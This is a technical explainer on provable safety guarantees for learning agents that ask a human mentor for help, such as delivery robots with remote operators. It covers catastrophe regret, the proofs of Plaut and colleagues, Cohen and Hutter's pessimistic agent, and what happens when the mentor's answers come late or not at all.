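# Safety guarantees for learning agents when the mentor is delayed or only sometimes available

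## Learning with a mentor, and three ways the mentor can fail to answer in time

A learning agent is a program that gets better at a task by acting and observing the results. Most of the mathematics about such agents concerns trial and error, and assumes that a bad trial does little harm because the agent can do better next time. But an agent can also make errors that no later behaviour can repair, such as a car crash. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls these errors catastrophes.

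One way to protect a learning agent from catastrophe is to give it a mentor, a person or trusted policy that it can ask for the right action when it meets something unfamiliar. Researchers have proved that such an agent can do almost as well as its mentor while asking less and less often. Their proofs assume that the mentor is always available and answers before the agent has to act. Real mentors look after many machines at once and communicate with them over a network, so an answer may come late or never. Few published theorems address how much of the guarantee remains in those cases.

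### A robot and its operator

Sidewalk delivery robots, for example, already work roughly this way. Serve Robotics had 2,000 of them in 20 cities in spring 2026 (Axios, *Robots learn to ask humans for help*, 2026). About 100 robots from Serve and its competitor Coco Robotics operate in Chicago, and both companies employ remote operators who monitor and help control them (GRASP Lab, *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, 2026).

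Picture one such robot with one operator. Time runs in steps, from 1 to a horizon $T$. In the protocol of Plaut and colleagues, each step $t$ goes like this:

1. The robot observes its state $s_t$: where it is, what the traffic is doing, who is standing at the kerb.
2. The robot decides whether to send a query, which is one request to the mentor about this one state.
3. If it sent a query, it receives $\pi^m(s_t)$, the action that the operator would take in that state. If it sent none, it receives nothing.
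4. The robot takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves on to the next state.

The robot receives its answer in the same step as it asks, before it moves. Other work on mentors also assumes no delay. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), asking is an action, and the advisor then acts in the agent's place during that round. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the mentor likewise selects the action for the agent at the time step when the agent defers.

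Plaut and colleagues' robot also never sees a score for its actions, so it learns only from the operator's answers. They withhold the score because in real life one finds out whether a catastrophe happened, but never how probable it was. For example, a robot that crossed a tram line a second before the tram cannot tell whether it ran a 1% risk or a 50% risk.

### Regret, and why a small average is not enough

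Regret is how much worse the agent does than some comparison policy. Textbooks usually compare with the best possible policy. Plaut and colleagues compare with the mentor: start both from the same situation, let each run for $T$ steps, and subtract the agent's expected total reward from the mentor's:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t))-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

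Here $s^m_t$ is the state the mentor would have reached by step $t$, and $r$ is the reward for an action in a state.

The usual target is sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. Suppose the robot makes $2\sqrt{T}$ mistakes that its operator would have avoided. That is 200 mistakes over 10,000 steps (2%) and 2,000 over a million steps (0.2%). The mistake rate keeps falling while the total keeps rising, which should be acceptable if each mistake is as minor as a cold pizza.

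If a mistake can mean a robot under a truck, the sum of rewards is a poor guide. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore give each step a different kind of payoff. They write $\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$ for the probability that step $t$ passes without catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of getting through the whole run is the product of these numbers, and the regret is a difference between two products:

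$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$$

Small risks at each step can greatly reduce a product even when they barely change a sum. A robot that is 99.9% safe at every step has an excellent average, but its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is $0.999^{1000}$, about 37%. The table shows this case and three others in which the risk per step shrinks as the horizon grows, assuming the mentor runs no risk.

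| Risk at each step | Risk summed over all steps | Chance of surviving 1,000 steps | Chance of surviving 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, whatever the horizon | grows like $T$ | 37% | under 0.01% |
| $1/\sqrt{T}$ | grows like $\sqrt{T}$ | practically nil | practically nil |
| $1/T$ | stays at 1 | 37% | 37% |
| $1/T^{1.5}$ | shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ | 97% | 99% |

A risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$ per step meets the sublinear standard, but it almost surely destroys the robot. Even a risk of $1/T$ per step gives the robot close to a two-in-three chance of being destroyed. Survival becomes likely only when the summed risk goes to zero. A guarantee against catastrophe needs this condition, called subconstant regret. The 2025 paper keeps the same target but compares the logarithms of the two products. It also adds a version with sums, which can be read as the total irreversible damage.

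Subconstant regret is possible even though risk only accumulates during a run, because the designer chooses the agent's settings to suit $T$, the planned length of the whole run. A robot that will run for a million steps gets a stricter rule about when to ask than one that will run for a thousand, and it follows that rule from the first step.

These guarantees measure the agent against its mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor. In March 2026 a Coco robot hit a Chicago bus shelter after its remote operator chose a path through the shelter. The robot's sensors had trouble detecting the glass in the dull light. A robot with zero regret relative to that operator would have hit the shelter too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell acknowledge this limit. They want high-stakes applications to have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that where no such mentor exists, it may be better to drop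 the application.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

The robot needs help because it can't always tell a safe action from a disastrous one. Suppose that on its first day it comes to two unmarked ramps. One leads to the streets where its customers live and the other drops into a canal. The robot has tried neither, and its sensors show no difference between them. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action brings high reward forever, another brings low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which.

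Kosoy gives a version that amounts to a short proof. In one world, action *a* earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 whatever the agent does next. In a second world, *a* and *b* are swapped. Before its first move the agent has no evidence about which world it is in, so it must choose *b* with the same probability $p$ in both. Its expected loss over $T$ steps is about $pT$ in the first world and about $(1-p)T$ in the second. These add up to about $T$, so at least one of them is about $T/2$ or more. Neither choosing at random nor using a better learning algorithm helps, because the agent may get its first informative observation only by entering the zero-reward state.

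Much of learning theory assumes this difficulty away. Some theorems require that the agent can get from every state to every other state, so it can always recover. Others return the agent to the start after each episode. The definition of success can also hide the difficulty. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) studied agents whose performance converges to the best possible from their current state. They observed that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" state satisfies this definition, because every policy does equally badly there. The regret formula for rewards given above avoids this problem by letting the mentor keep its own sequence of states. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent does not, the difference in reward adds to the agent's regret at every remaining step. The product formula needs no second sequence because it counts the risk when the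 agent takes it.

Thorough exploration is dangerous in a quite general sense. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are guaranteed to become optimal, in the 2011 sense, in every environment a computer could simulate. They showed that if the true environment does not offer near-perfect reward forever, then with probability 1 every describable event either happens to the agent or moves permanently out of its reach. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so limited that it could no longer destroy itself if it tried.

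The agent has to get the missing information from somewhere other than trial and error. Designers can build it in, for instance by telling the agent exactly which actions are forbidden or by giving it one policy they know to be safe. Kosoy argues that what people know about danger is often complex and partly intuitive, which makes it hard to specify and makes a human in the loop attractive. In the two-ramp example, one answer from an operator who knows the canal reduces the expected loss in the worse of the two worlds from at least $T/2$ to zero.

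### Late, rationed and absent answers

An answer is late if it arrives some steps after its query. The delay, written $D$ when it is constant, is the number of steps in between, and the query is outstanding until the answer arrives. Part of the delay is transmission time. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven US self-driving vehicle companies about the links between their vehicles and remote helpers. Among those that gave figures, average one-way times ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and one company reported a worst case of 500. Motional's round trip took 300 milliseconds out and 80 back, not counting the helper's thinking time. If a robot makes ten decisions a second, a link like that alone gives $D=4$, and a helper who needs five seconds to look at the picture pushes $D$ above 50.

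Rationing limits how many questions get answered at all. The limit may be a query budget, which caps the number of queries in total or per day, or a capacity $C$, which caps the number outstanding at once. Capacity depends mostly on staffing. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Rojas (2026) relays in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that one operator in Seoul now supervises more than 20 delivery robots, up from two or three, because each delivery needs about an eighth of the help it once did.

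That economy depends on the robots not all needing help at the same time. If each of 20 robots independently needs the operator 2% of the time, two or more need help at once about 6% of the time, and the queue stays short. If something raises each robot's need to 20%, that figure becomes 93%.

Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived in a spike. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the spike created a backlog, and some late responses added to the congestion. The delay came from a shortage of capacity. The company's remedy was to give the cars more information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

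The same power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios's *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A vehicle without a network connection cannot reach its mentor. An intermittent mentor is one the agent can reach only some of the time. The agent therefore needs a fallback policy, a rule for what to do when it cannot rely on its own judgement and has no answer from the mentor. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their vehicles typically pull over, and the office pointed out that this assumes a vehicle can do so without advice. The simplest fallback is a waiting action, which keeps the agent safe and its situation unchanged, but one is not always available.

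At first, the robot can't tell a late answer from an absent one. After ten steps without a reply, it may not know whether the operator is busy or the link has failed, and unless something reports the failure, it has to choose a fallback without knowing how long the silence will last. A query budget is easier to handle in this respect, because the robot can count its remaining queries and plan around them.

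### Answers needed before acting, and answers needed only for learning

The robot at the two ramps needs its answer before it moves, because even a correct answer is no help once it has rolled down the wrong ramp. Other questions can be answered later. For example, a robot on a familiar pavement might pass a parked van on the left, as it always does, and ask the operator afterwards whether the right would have been better. The reply comes too late for this van, but it helps the robot pass the next one better.

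In learning theory, the mentor's answer can come before or after the agent acts. In the standard model of online learning, the agent commits to an action and then sees the correct one. Plaut and colleagues call an algorithm query-agnostic if its action never depends on the answer from the same step. In their models with catastrophe, the answer comes before the action. Their final algorithm uses answers in both ways. In an unfamiliar state, the agent asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action. In a familiar state, it follows its own prediction, and at random moments it also asks what the mentor would have done, only to correct that prediction.

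Software agents raise the same timing issue when they edit files or send payments. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on the supervision of such agents, argues that a human in the loop provides no meaningful control if that person arrives after the consequential change. It also allows that a step which only reads information may need no interruption.

Unavailability does different damage depending on what the answer was for:

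| | Answer needed before acting | Answer needed only for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Late | The robot must wait safely or act without the answer. | The robot learns the same thing $D$ steps later and may repeat an error in the meantime. |
| Rationed | A question spent at a harmless fork is missing at a dangerous one. | The robot's predictions improve more slowly. |
| Absent | The fallback policy decides what happens. | Learning stops until the mentor returns. |

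A mentor's answer can guide the robot's current choice, inform later ones, or do both. If the operator says "take the left ramp" after the robot has already gone left by luck, the answer is too late to guide that choice, but the robot can still store it for the next visit. Mistaking an urgent question for a routine one is more dangerous than the reverse, because the robot will act before it asks. It therefore needs a reliable way to recognize unfamiliar states before it has any answer.

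## How an agent that asks in unfamiliar states is proved safe

An agent can recognize an unfamiliar state by recording the states in which its mentor has answered and measuring how far the current state is from them. Plaut and colleagues based a safety proof on this test. Their agent asks for help whenever its record contains nothing relevant nearby, and otherwise follows an ordinary learning algorithm. As the horizon $T$ grows, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe relative to its mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

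The proof is a chain of three reductions, each of which turns any algorithm that works in one setting into one that works in a harder setting. The chain starts with a predictor that receives the right answer after every step and ends with an agent that earns nearly its mentor's reward in an environment where some steps are irreversible. An earlier paper by Plaut and colleagues, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved the part about avoiding catastrophe for one algorithm and left achieving high reward as an open problem.

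### Similar states share an answer

Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a tram line, and its state is a single number, the seconds until the next tram. The operator crosses if the gap is long enough and waits otherwise. The robot will hardly ever see exactly the same gap twice, so it has to carry answers over from one gap to another. Local generalization is the assumption that it can:

$$\left|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\right|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

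Here $\mu_t$ is again the chance of getting through step $t$ without catastrophe. The first term is that chance when the mentor's own action in $s$ is taken. The second is the chance when the action the mentor chose in another state $s'$ is used in $s$. The two can differ by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the states. If $L$ is 0.02 per second and the operator crossed at a gap of 9.4 seconds, then crossing at 9.1 seconds is at most 0.6 percentage points less safe than whatever the operator would do there.

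The assumption implies that crossing and waiting must be almost equally safe at the point where the mentor switches from one to the other, because two gaps on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close. If one action is safe there and the other fatal, the assumption is violated unless the state encoding puts the two sides far apart. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good encoding would have to treat the two spots as dissimilar.

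The agent doesn't need to know this encoding or the value of $L$, only how far the current state is from the nearest relevant state in its record. Local generalization also follows from a more familiar assumption. If the safety of each fixed action changes with the state at a rate of at most $L$, and the mentor always picks the safest action, then local generalization holds with constant $2L$, because moving the comparison from $s$ to $s'$ and back loses at most $L\lVert s-s'\rVert$ each way.

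Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without one, every departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, so the agent would have to make no mistakes in the whole run. Plaut and colleagues showed that an agent that asks on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero cannot do this, even when the mentor's policy is simple.

### What makes a mentor's policy learnable

The agent starts with a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, one of which is the mentor's. In the tram example, each candidate is a threshold, such as "cross if the gap exceeds 8 seconds", and the robot doesn't know which threshold its operator uses. Each candidate gives exactly one action per state, so the model doesn't cover an operator who gives different answers in the same state. The set also has to be simple enough, because if the candidates can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that rarely asks is nearly certain to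 cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

Learning theorists measure the simplicity of $\Pi$ by its Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes that an imaginary opponent, who picks the states and the right answers, can force on the best possible predictor while keeping the answers consistent with some policy in $\Pi$. Suppose the operator's threshold is one of 16 whole numbers of seconds. In each round, the opponent shows a gap in the middle of the remaining candidates and declares the robot's prediction wrong. This halves the candidates, so the game ends after four mistakes. If the Littlestone dimension is a finite number $d$, a predictor that sees every right answer can keep its mistakes to $d$, however long it runs.

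If the threshold can be any number, the halving never ends and the Littlestone dimension is infinite. Plaut and colleagues cover such cases by restricting the opponent and using a weaker measure, the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). This is the largest number of states on which the policies in $\Pi$ can produce every combination of answers. For thresholds it is one, because either answer is possible at any single gap, but no threshold policy crosses at 6 seconds and waits at 10.

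The restriction, called smoothness, is that the opponent picks a probability distribution over states instead of an exact state, and may give no set of states more than $1/\sigma$ times its probability under some fixed baseline. After 20 halvings, the interval that still contains the threshold is about a millionth of its original length. With a uniform baseline and $\sigma=0.1$, the opponent's chance of hitting that interval is at most about 1 in 100,000. The expected number of mistakes then grows no faster than $d\log T+1/\sigma$.

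Both measures are for choices between two actions. With more actions, the agent can run one yes-or-no predictor for each.

### Learning from random questions

A predictor that needs the right answer after every step would occupy the operator full time, so the first reduction uses fewer answers. At each step, the agent asks with probability $k/T$, where $k$ is the number of questions it expects to ask over the whole run of $T$ steps. It updates the predictor only on the steps where it asked.

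One suitable predictor keeps a weight on each candidate policy and predicts "cross" with a probability equal to the total weight of the candidates that would cross. When an answer arrives, the predictor divides the weight of every wrong candidate by $e$ (about 2.7), then rescales all the weights so they add up to one again.

The coin ignores both the state and the prediction, so the steps with questions are a fair sample of all steps. If the predictor makes at most $R(k)$ mistakes in expectation when it sees $k$ steps with answers, then the agent's expected number of mistakes over all $T$ steps is at most

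$$\frac{T}{k}\,R(k)$$

because each mistake in the sample stands for $T/k$ mistakes in the whole run. With a million steps, 100,000 questions and a Littlestone dimension of 5, that is at most 50 mistakes.

### Asking when nothing similar is on record

Fifty mistakes are harmless in front of a shop window but could be ruinous at a tram line. The second reduction limits how much each mistake can cost. The agent runs the predictor from the first reduction, written $\Gamma$, inside a safety check. The designer sets a distance $\varepsilon$, and the agent starts with an empty record $X$. Each step $t$ of the algorithm then goes like this:

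1. The agent observes the state $s_t$.
2. It assembles a simulated history for $\Gamma$. For every earlier step, this contains the state, the action that $\Gamma$ proposed, and the mentor's answer if $\Gamma$'s own coin called for a question.
3. It tosses $\Gamma$'s coin for the current step.
4. It computes $\Gamma$'s proposed action $\tilde a_t$, without using any answer from the current step.
5. It searches $X$ for states in which the mentor chose that same action $\tilde a_t$, and measures the distance from $s_t$ to the nearest one.
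6. If that distance exceeds $\varepsilon$, or $X$ holds no such state, the agent queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and adds the state and the answer to $X$.
7. Otherwise the agent takes $\tilde a_t$. If the coin called for a question, it also queries the mentor, but the answer doesn't change the action.

Suppose the robot's record holds two answers, "cross" at 9.4 seconds and "wait" at 6.8 seconds, and $\varepsilon$ is half a second.

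| Gap now | Proposed action | Nearest record of the same action | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 s | cross | 9.4 s, 0.3 s away | crosses |
| 8.1 s | cross | 9.4 s, 1.3 s away | asks |
| 7.0 s | cross | 9.4 s, 2.4 s away | asks |
| 7.0 s | wait | 6.8 s, 0.2 s away | waits |

In the third row, the robot has an answer for a gap that differs by only 0.2 seconds, but that answer was "wait", which is no evidence that crossing is safe. So the robot tests the familiarity of a state together with a proposed action, and the same gap can be familiar for waiting but unfamiliar for crossing.

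The agent adds answers from unfamiliar states to $X$, but $\Gamma$ learns from them only if its coin flip also triggered a question on that step. If $\Gamma$ learned from all of them, unfamiliar states would be overrepresented in its sample, and the argument for the first reduction would fail.

The safety proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the loss from each. The agent loses nothing when it queries in an unfamiliar state, because it then copies the mentor, or when it follows a correct proposal. It can lose only by following a wrong proposal in a familiar state. In that case, $X$ contains a state $s'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $s_t$ where the mentor chose the proposed action. By local generalization, taking that action in $s_t$ lowers the survival probability by at most $L\varepsilon$ compared with the mentor's choice in $s_t$.

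The summed loss is therefore at most $L\varepsilon$ times the number of mistakes. A product of survival probabilities falls by no more than the sum of the individual losses, so the agent's overall chance of survival is below the mentor's by at most the same amount. For regret defined with logarithms, Plaut and colleagues divide the bound by $\mu_0$, the lowest survival probability of any action, which they assume is above zero.

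The proof must also show that the agent doesn't ask too often. It takes the unfamiliar states where the proposal was right and groups them by action. Any two states in a group are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, because otherwise the agent would have found the earlier one in its record and not asked about the later one. Only about $1/\varepsilon^n$ states this far apart fit into a bounded region of $n$ dimensions. Unfamiliar states where the proposal was wrong can be closer together, but there are no more of them than mistakes. The total number of questions is therefore about $k$ random ones, plus the number of mistakes, plus $1/\varepsilon^n$.

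A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes each mistake less harmful but adds questions, so the proof requires a predictor that makes very few mistakes. General-purpose prediction algorithms have regret of about $\sqrt{T}$, which is 1,000 for a million steps. $\varepsilon$ would have to be well below 0.001 to keep the combined harm of 1,000 mistakes small. In two dimensions, covering the state space at that distance takes over a million questions, which is more than one per step.

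### From avoiding catastrophe to high reward

A robot that never leaves its depot avoids trams but delivers nothing, so safety alone does not make an agent useful. The third reduction shows that the algorithm just described, unchanged, also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor. The environment is now a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. It may contain states from which the agent can never return.

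Plaut and colleagues split the regret in two by asking what the mentor would have earned in the states that the agent visited:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t))-r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\big]}_{\text{loss from being in worse states}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))-r(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{loss from taking worse actions}}$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the loss from worse actions is at most the number of mistakes.

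The loss from worse states is harder to bound, because one wrong turn can leave the agent in a bad region for the rest of the run. The agent never observes $\mu_t$, so its behaviour can't depend on it, and the catastrophe bound holds simultaneously for every choice of $\mu_t$ that satisfies local generalization. For any set of states, such as the streets where the customers live, we can therefore define $\mu_t$ as the probability that the next state belongs to that set, so that "catastrophe" means landing outside it. Each step can move the agent's distribution over states a little further from the mentor's, and the catastrophe bound limits the sum of these shifts.

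If the catastrophe bound is $R$, then at every step the agent's chance of being in any given set of states is at most $R$ below the mentor's. The expected loss from worse states is at most $R$ per step, and at most $TR$ over $T$ steps. If $R$ goes to zero as $T$ grows, this total is sublinear in $T$.

The argument also needs local generalization for the environment's transitions. If the agent uses the mentor's action from a similar state, the probability of any event at the next step can change by at most $L$ times the distance between the two states. Rewards don't need to satisfy local generalization.

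Maillard and colleagues, as well as Kosoy, had earlier proved regret bounds for agents with outside help in environments with irreversible steps, but only for a finite number of states, where an agent with enough time could ask about every state.

### What the bounds amount to

Plaut and colleagues set $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes is then $T/k=T^{1/(2n+2)}$. Multiplying this by $\varepsilon$ gives a catastrophe regret of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, and multiplying that by $T$ gives the regret in reward. The table evaluates these formulas for a run of a million steps.

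| | Order of growth | $n=1$ | $n=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance $\varepsilon$ | $T^{-1/(n+1)}$ | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Mistaken proposals | $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ | 32 | 6 |
| Catastrophe regret | $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| Mentor queries | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ | 31,600 | 178,000 |
| Regret in reward | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ | 31,600 | 178,000 |

With one dimension, the agent asks on about 3% of its steps, and its risk of catastrophe is about 3 percentage points higher than its mentor's. With three dimensions, both figures rise to about 18, and with ten they would be 53. A robot's camera images have far more than ten dimensions unless they are compressed first.

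Catastrophe regret falls slowly as the agent runs longer. Reducing it to 0.01 takes $T=100^{2n+2}$ steps, which is $10^8$ for $n=1$ and $10^{16}$ for $n=3$. At ten decisions a second, that is about four months for $n=1$ and 32 million years for $n=3$.

The omitted factors loosen the bound further. At a million steps $\log T$ is about 14, so even with $L=d=1$ the three-dimensional figure of 0.18 becomes about 2.5, and a probability bound above one guarantees nothing. These are worst-case upper limits, and an agent may do much better in a benign environment, but the theorem offers little numerical assurance for a real robot. It is valuable because it shows that an agent can stay safe while relying less on its mentor over time.

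The earlier algorithm has catastrophe regret of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and makes on the order of $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ queries. For a million steps and $n=1$, these expressions equal 0.01 and 100,000, so the newer settings give about three times the catastrophe regret with about a third of the queries.

Extra structure can improve on both. Plaut and colleagues gave an algorithm for one-dimensional states and a mentor whose action switches only a limited number of times along the line. It divides the line into intervals, asks once in each, and splits an interval after using it often. Over $T$ steps, it makes $T^{3/4}$ queries and has catastrophe regret of order $T^{-1/2}$, which is 0.001 when $T$ is a million. It works even against the opponent who halves forever. That opponent can still force mistakes, but they fall closer and closer to the operator's threshold, where crossing and waiting are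 almost equally safe.

Irreversibility doesn't seem to cause the poor exponents, since Ortner and Ryabko had obtained the same exponent, $(2n+1)/(2n+2)$, for regret in infinite state spaces where the agent can recover from every error. A higher dimension $n$ worsens the exponent in both cases because the number of small regions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with $n$.

### When the answer has to arrive

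The three settings in the chain differ in when the agent sees the mentor's answer, as Plaut and colleagues set out in a comparison of their models:

| Setting | Target for regret | When the agent sees the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard active learning, where catastrophe is impossible | Sublinear | After choosing its action |
| Avoiding catastrophe | Subconstant | Before choosing its action |
| High reward with irreversible steps | Sublinear | Before choosing its action |

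The safety proof relies at one point on the mentor answering before the agent acts. When the agent queries an unfamiliar state, it loses nothing because it copies the answer. If the answer comes a step late, the agent has to act without it, and local generalization doesn't limit the resulting loss because the record contains no similar state. The random questions don't have this problem because their answers never affect the current action.

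The bounds also indicate that about $T^{n/(n+1)}$ questions concern unfamiliar states and about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ are random. For a million steps and $n=1$, that is roughly 1,000 questions about unfamiliar states, which are urgent, and 31,600 random ones, which can wait. For $n=3$, it is roughly 31,600 and 178,000. Constants could shift these figures considerably, but the urgent questions' share of the total approaches zero as $T$ grows. An operator could answer only the urgent questions promptly and still preserve the part of the proof that depends on timing. The proof doesn't cover when these questions will come, though, and a robot that enters a new district may send many in a row.

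### Limits that the authors acknowledge

The algorithm relies on perfect measurements of the distance between states. Errors within a constant factor would do limited damage. For example, if the robot's measurements were never less than half the true distance, the loss from a mistake could be $2L\varepsilon$ instead of $L\varepsilon$. A detector that sometimes classifies a new state as familiar is more dangerous, because the loss from a mistake there has no such limit. Plaut and colleagues compare their requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

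Experiments suggest that existing detectors can fall well short. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the wall there. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor when a detector flagged the situation as unfamiliar. Several established detectors did no better than asking at random. The best results came from two simple rules: ask when the agent's favourite action has a low probability, or ask with a fixed probability at every step. Plaut cautions that the second rule works only because running to the wall does no harm in this game. A robot using that rule near a tram line might cross the line before it asked for help.

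The agent must also know the policy class $\Pi$ in advance and observe its state completely. Knowing $\Pi$ is a standard assumption in learning theory, but it is hard to check when the policy is a human operator's, because nobody has written down the rule the operator follows. The algorithm also requires a lot of computation. Its concrete version replaces $\Pi$ with a finite list of up to $(41T)^d$ policies, where $T$ is the number of steps and $d$ is the VC dimension, and updates a weight for each. For a million steps, that is up to 41 million policies if the VC dimension is 1, and about $7\times10^{22}$ if it is 3. The paper states that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

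They suggest that an initial set of recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole state space by asking. They also acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available, and leave cautious learning without one to future work. Liaw and Plaut (2025) have since taken up this problem in *Learning When Not to Learn*.

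## Pessimistic and delegating agents: what each one needs the mentor for

An agent can decide when to ask for help without measuring distances between states. Cohen and Hutter designed one such agent, and Kosoy designed another. Both agents are Bayesian. Each starts with a set of hypotheses about how the world works, assigns each hypothesis a probability, and raises the probability of those that predict its observations well. It asks the mentor when no action looks safe enough or good enough under the hypotheses that are still plausible. The two agents use the mentor for different things, so an unanswered request causes a different problem for each.

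### Acting on the worst plausible case

In Cohen and Hutter's design, a hypothesis is a world-model, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any history. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy in a world-model is a weighted average of its expected rewards there, in which a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

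At each step the agent ranks its world-models by belief and takes them from the top until together they hold more than a share $\beta$ of the total. It then looks for the policy with the best worst case among the models it has taken:

$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

$\mathcal{M}^\beta_t$ is the set of models selected at step $t$, and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$. The pessimistic value is the worst-case value of the best policy.

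Suppose the delivery robot can take a shortcut through a park or stay on the pavement, and has three world-models:

| World-model | Belief | Value of the shortcut | Value of the pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortcut leads to the customer | 90% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The shortcut ends in a staircase that wrecks the robot | 8% | 0 | 0.7 |
| The pavement has a hole that wrecks the robot | 2% | 0.9 | 0 |

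An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over all three models and takes the shortcut, which scores 0.83 against the pavement's 0.69. With $\beta=0.95$, the pessimistic agent considers only the first two models and takes the pavement, because the shortcut's worst case is 0. With $\beta=0.99$, it considers all three models, and both routes have a worst case of 0, so it has no basis for choosing between them.

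It defers to the mentor in that last case, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition. It also defers at random. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's policy, each with probability equal to its belief in that model, and computes how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.95, the robot is sure that its operator would take the shortcut, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2. The shortcut is worth 0.9 in 92% of draws, which exceeds the pessimistic value of 0.7 by 0.2, and the random amount is below 0.2 a tenth of the time. The robot therefore defers on about 9% of such steps.

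### Three results, and the proof of the third

Cohen and Hutter prove three things, provided that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's hypotheses:

1. In the long run, the pessimistic policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's.
2. The probability of deferring goes to zero.
3. With high probability, the agent never causes an event that has never happened before. Either the mentor causes it first or it doesn't happen.

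The first two have no rates, so an operator can't use them to estimate how many calls to expect in a year. The agent can also do better than its mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns ½, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half.

The third result matters most for safety, because the event can be a catastrophe that nobody thought to describe. It only has to be one that a program could detect within limits on time and memory that the designer sets. For such an event $E$, the probability that the agent never causes it first is at least

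$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true world $\mu$, and $c_E$ is a constant that depends on the event. The proof has four steps:

1. Take a twin of the true world that is identical until $E$ happens and pays zero reward forever afterwards. The constant $c_E$ is the initial belief in this twin divided by the initial belief in the true world. While $E$ has not happened, the two predict the same things, so this ratio stays fixed.
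2. Belief in the true world rarely collapses. The chance that it ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$, whatever policy the agent follows.
3. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the twin therefore stays among the models that the agent considers. Any action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero.
4. If some policy has a worst-case value above zero, the agent prefers it and doesn't cause $E$. If none does, the zero condition holds and the mentor acts.

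The required $\beta$ can be very close to 1. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.001 and $c_E$ is 0.01, keeping the failure probability to 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor lead for a while before the agent starts, so that belief in the true world is already high. If that raises $w(\mu)$ to 0.5, a $\beta$ of 0.99995 is enough. A smaller $\beta$ leaves out more doomsday models and should make the zero condition rarer, so the time an operator spends before launch could reduce urgent calls later.

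### What the pessimistic agent can do when nobody answers

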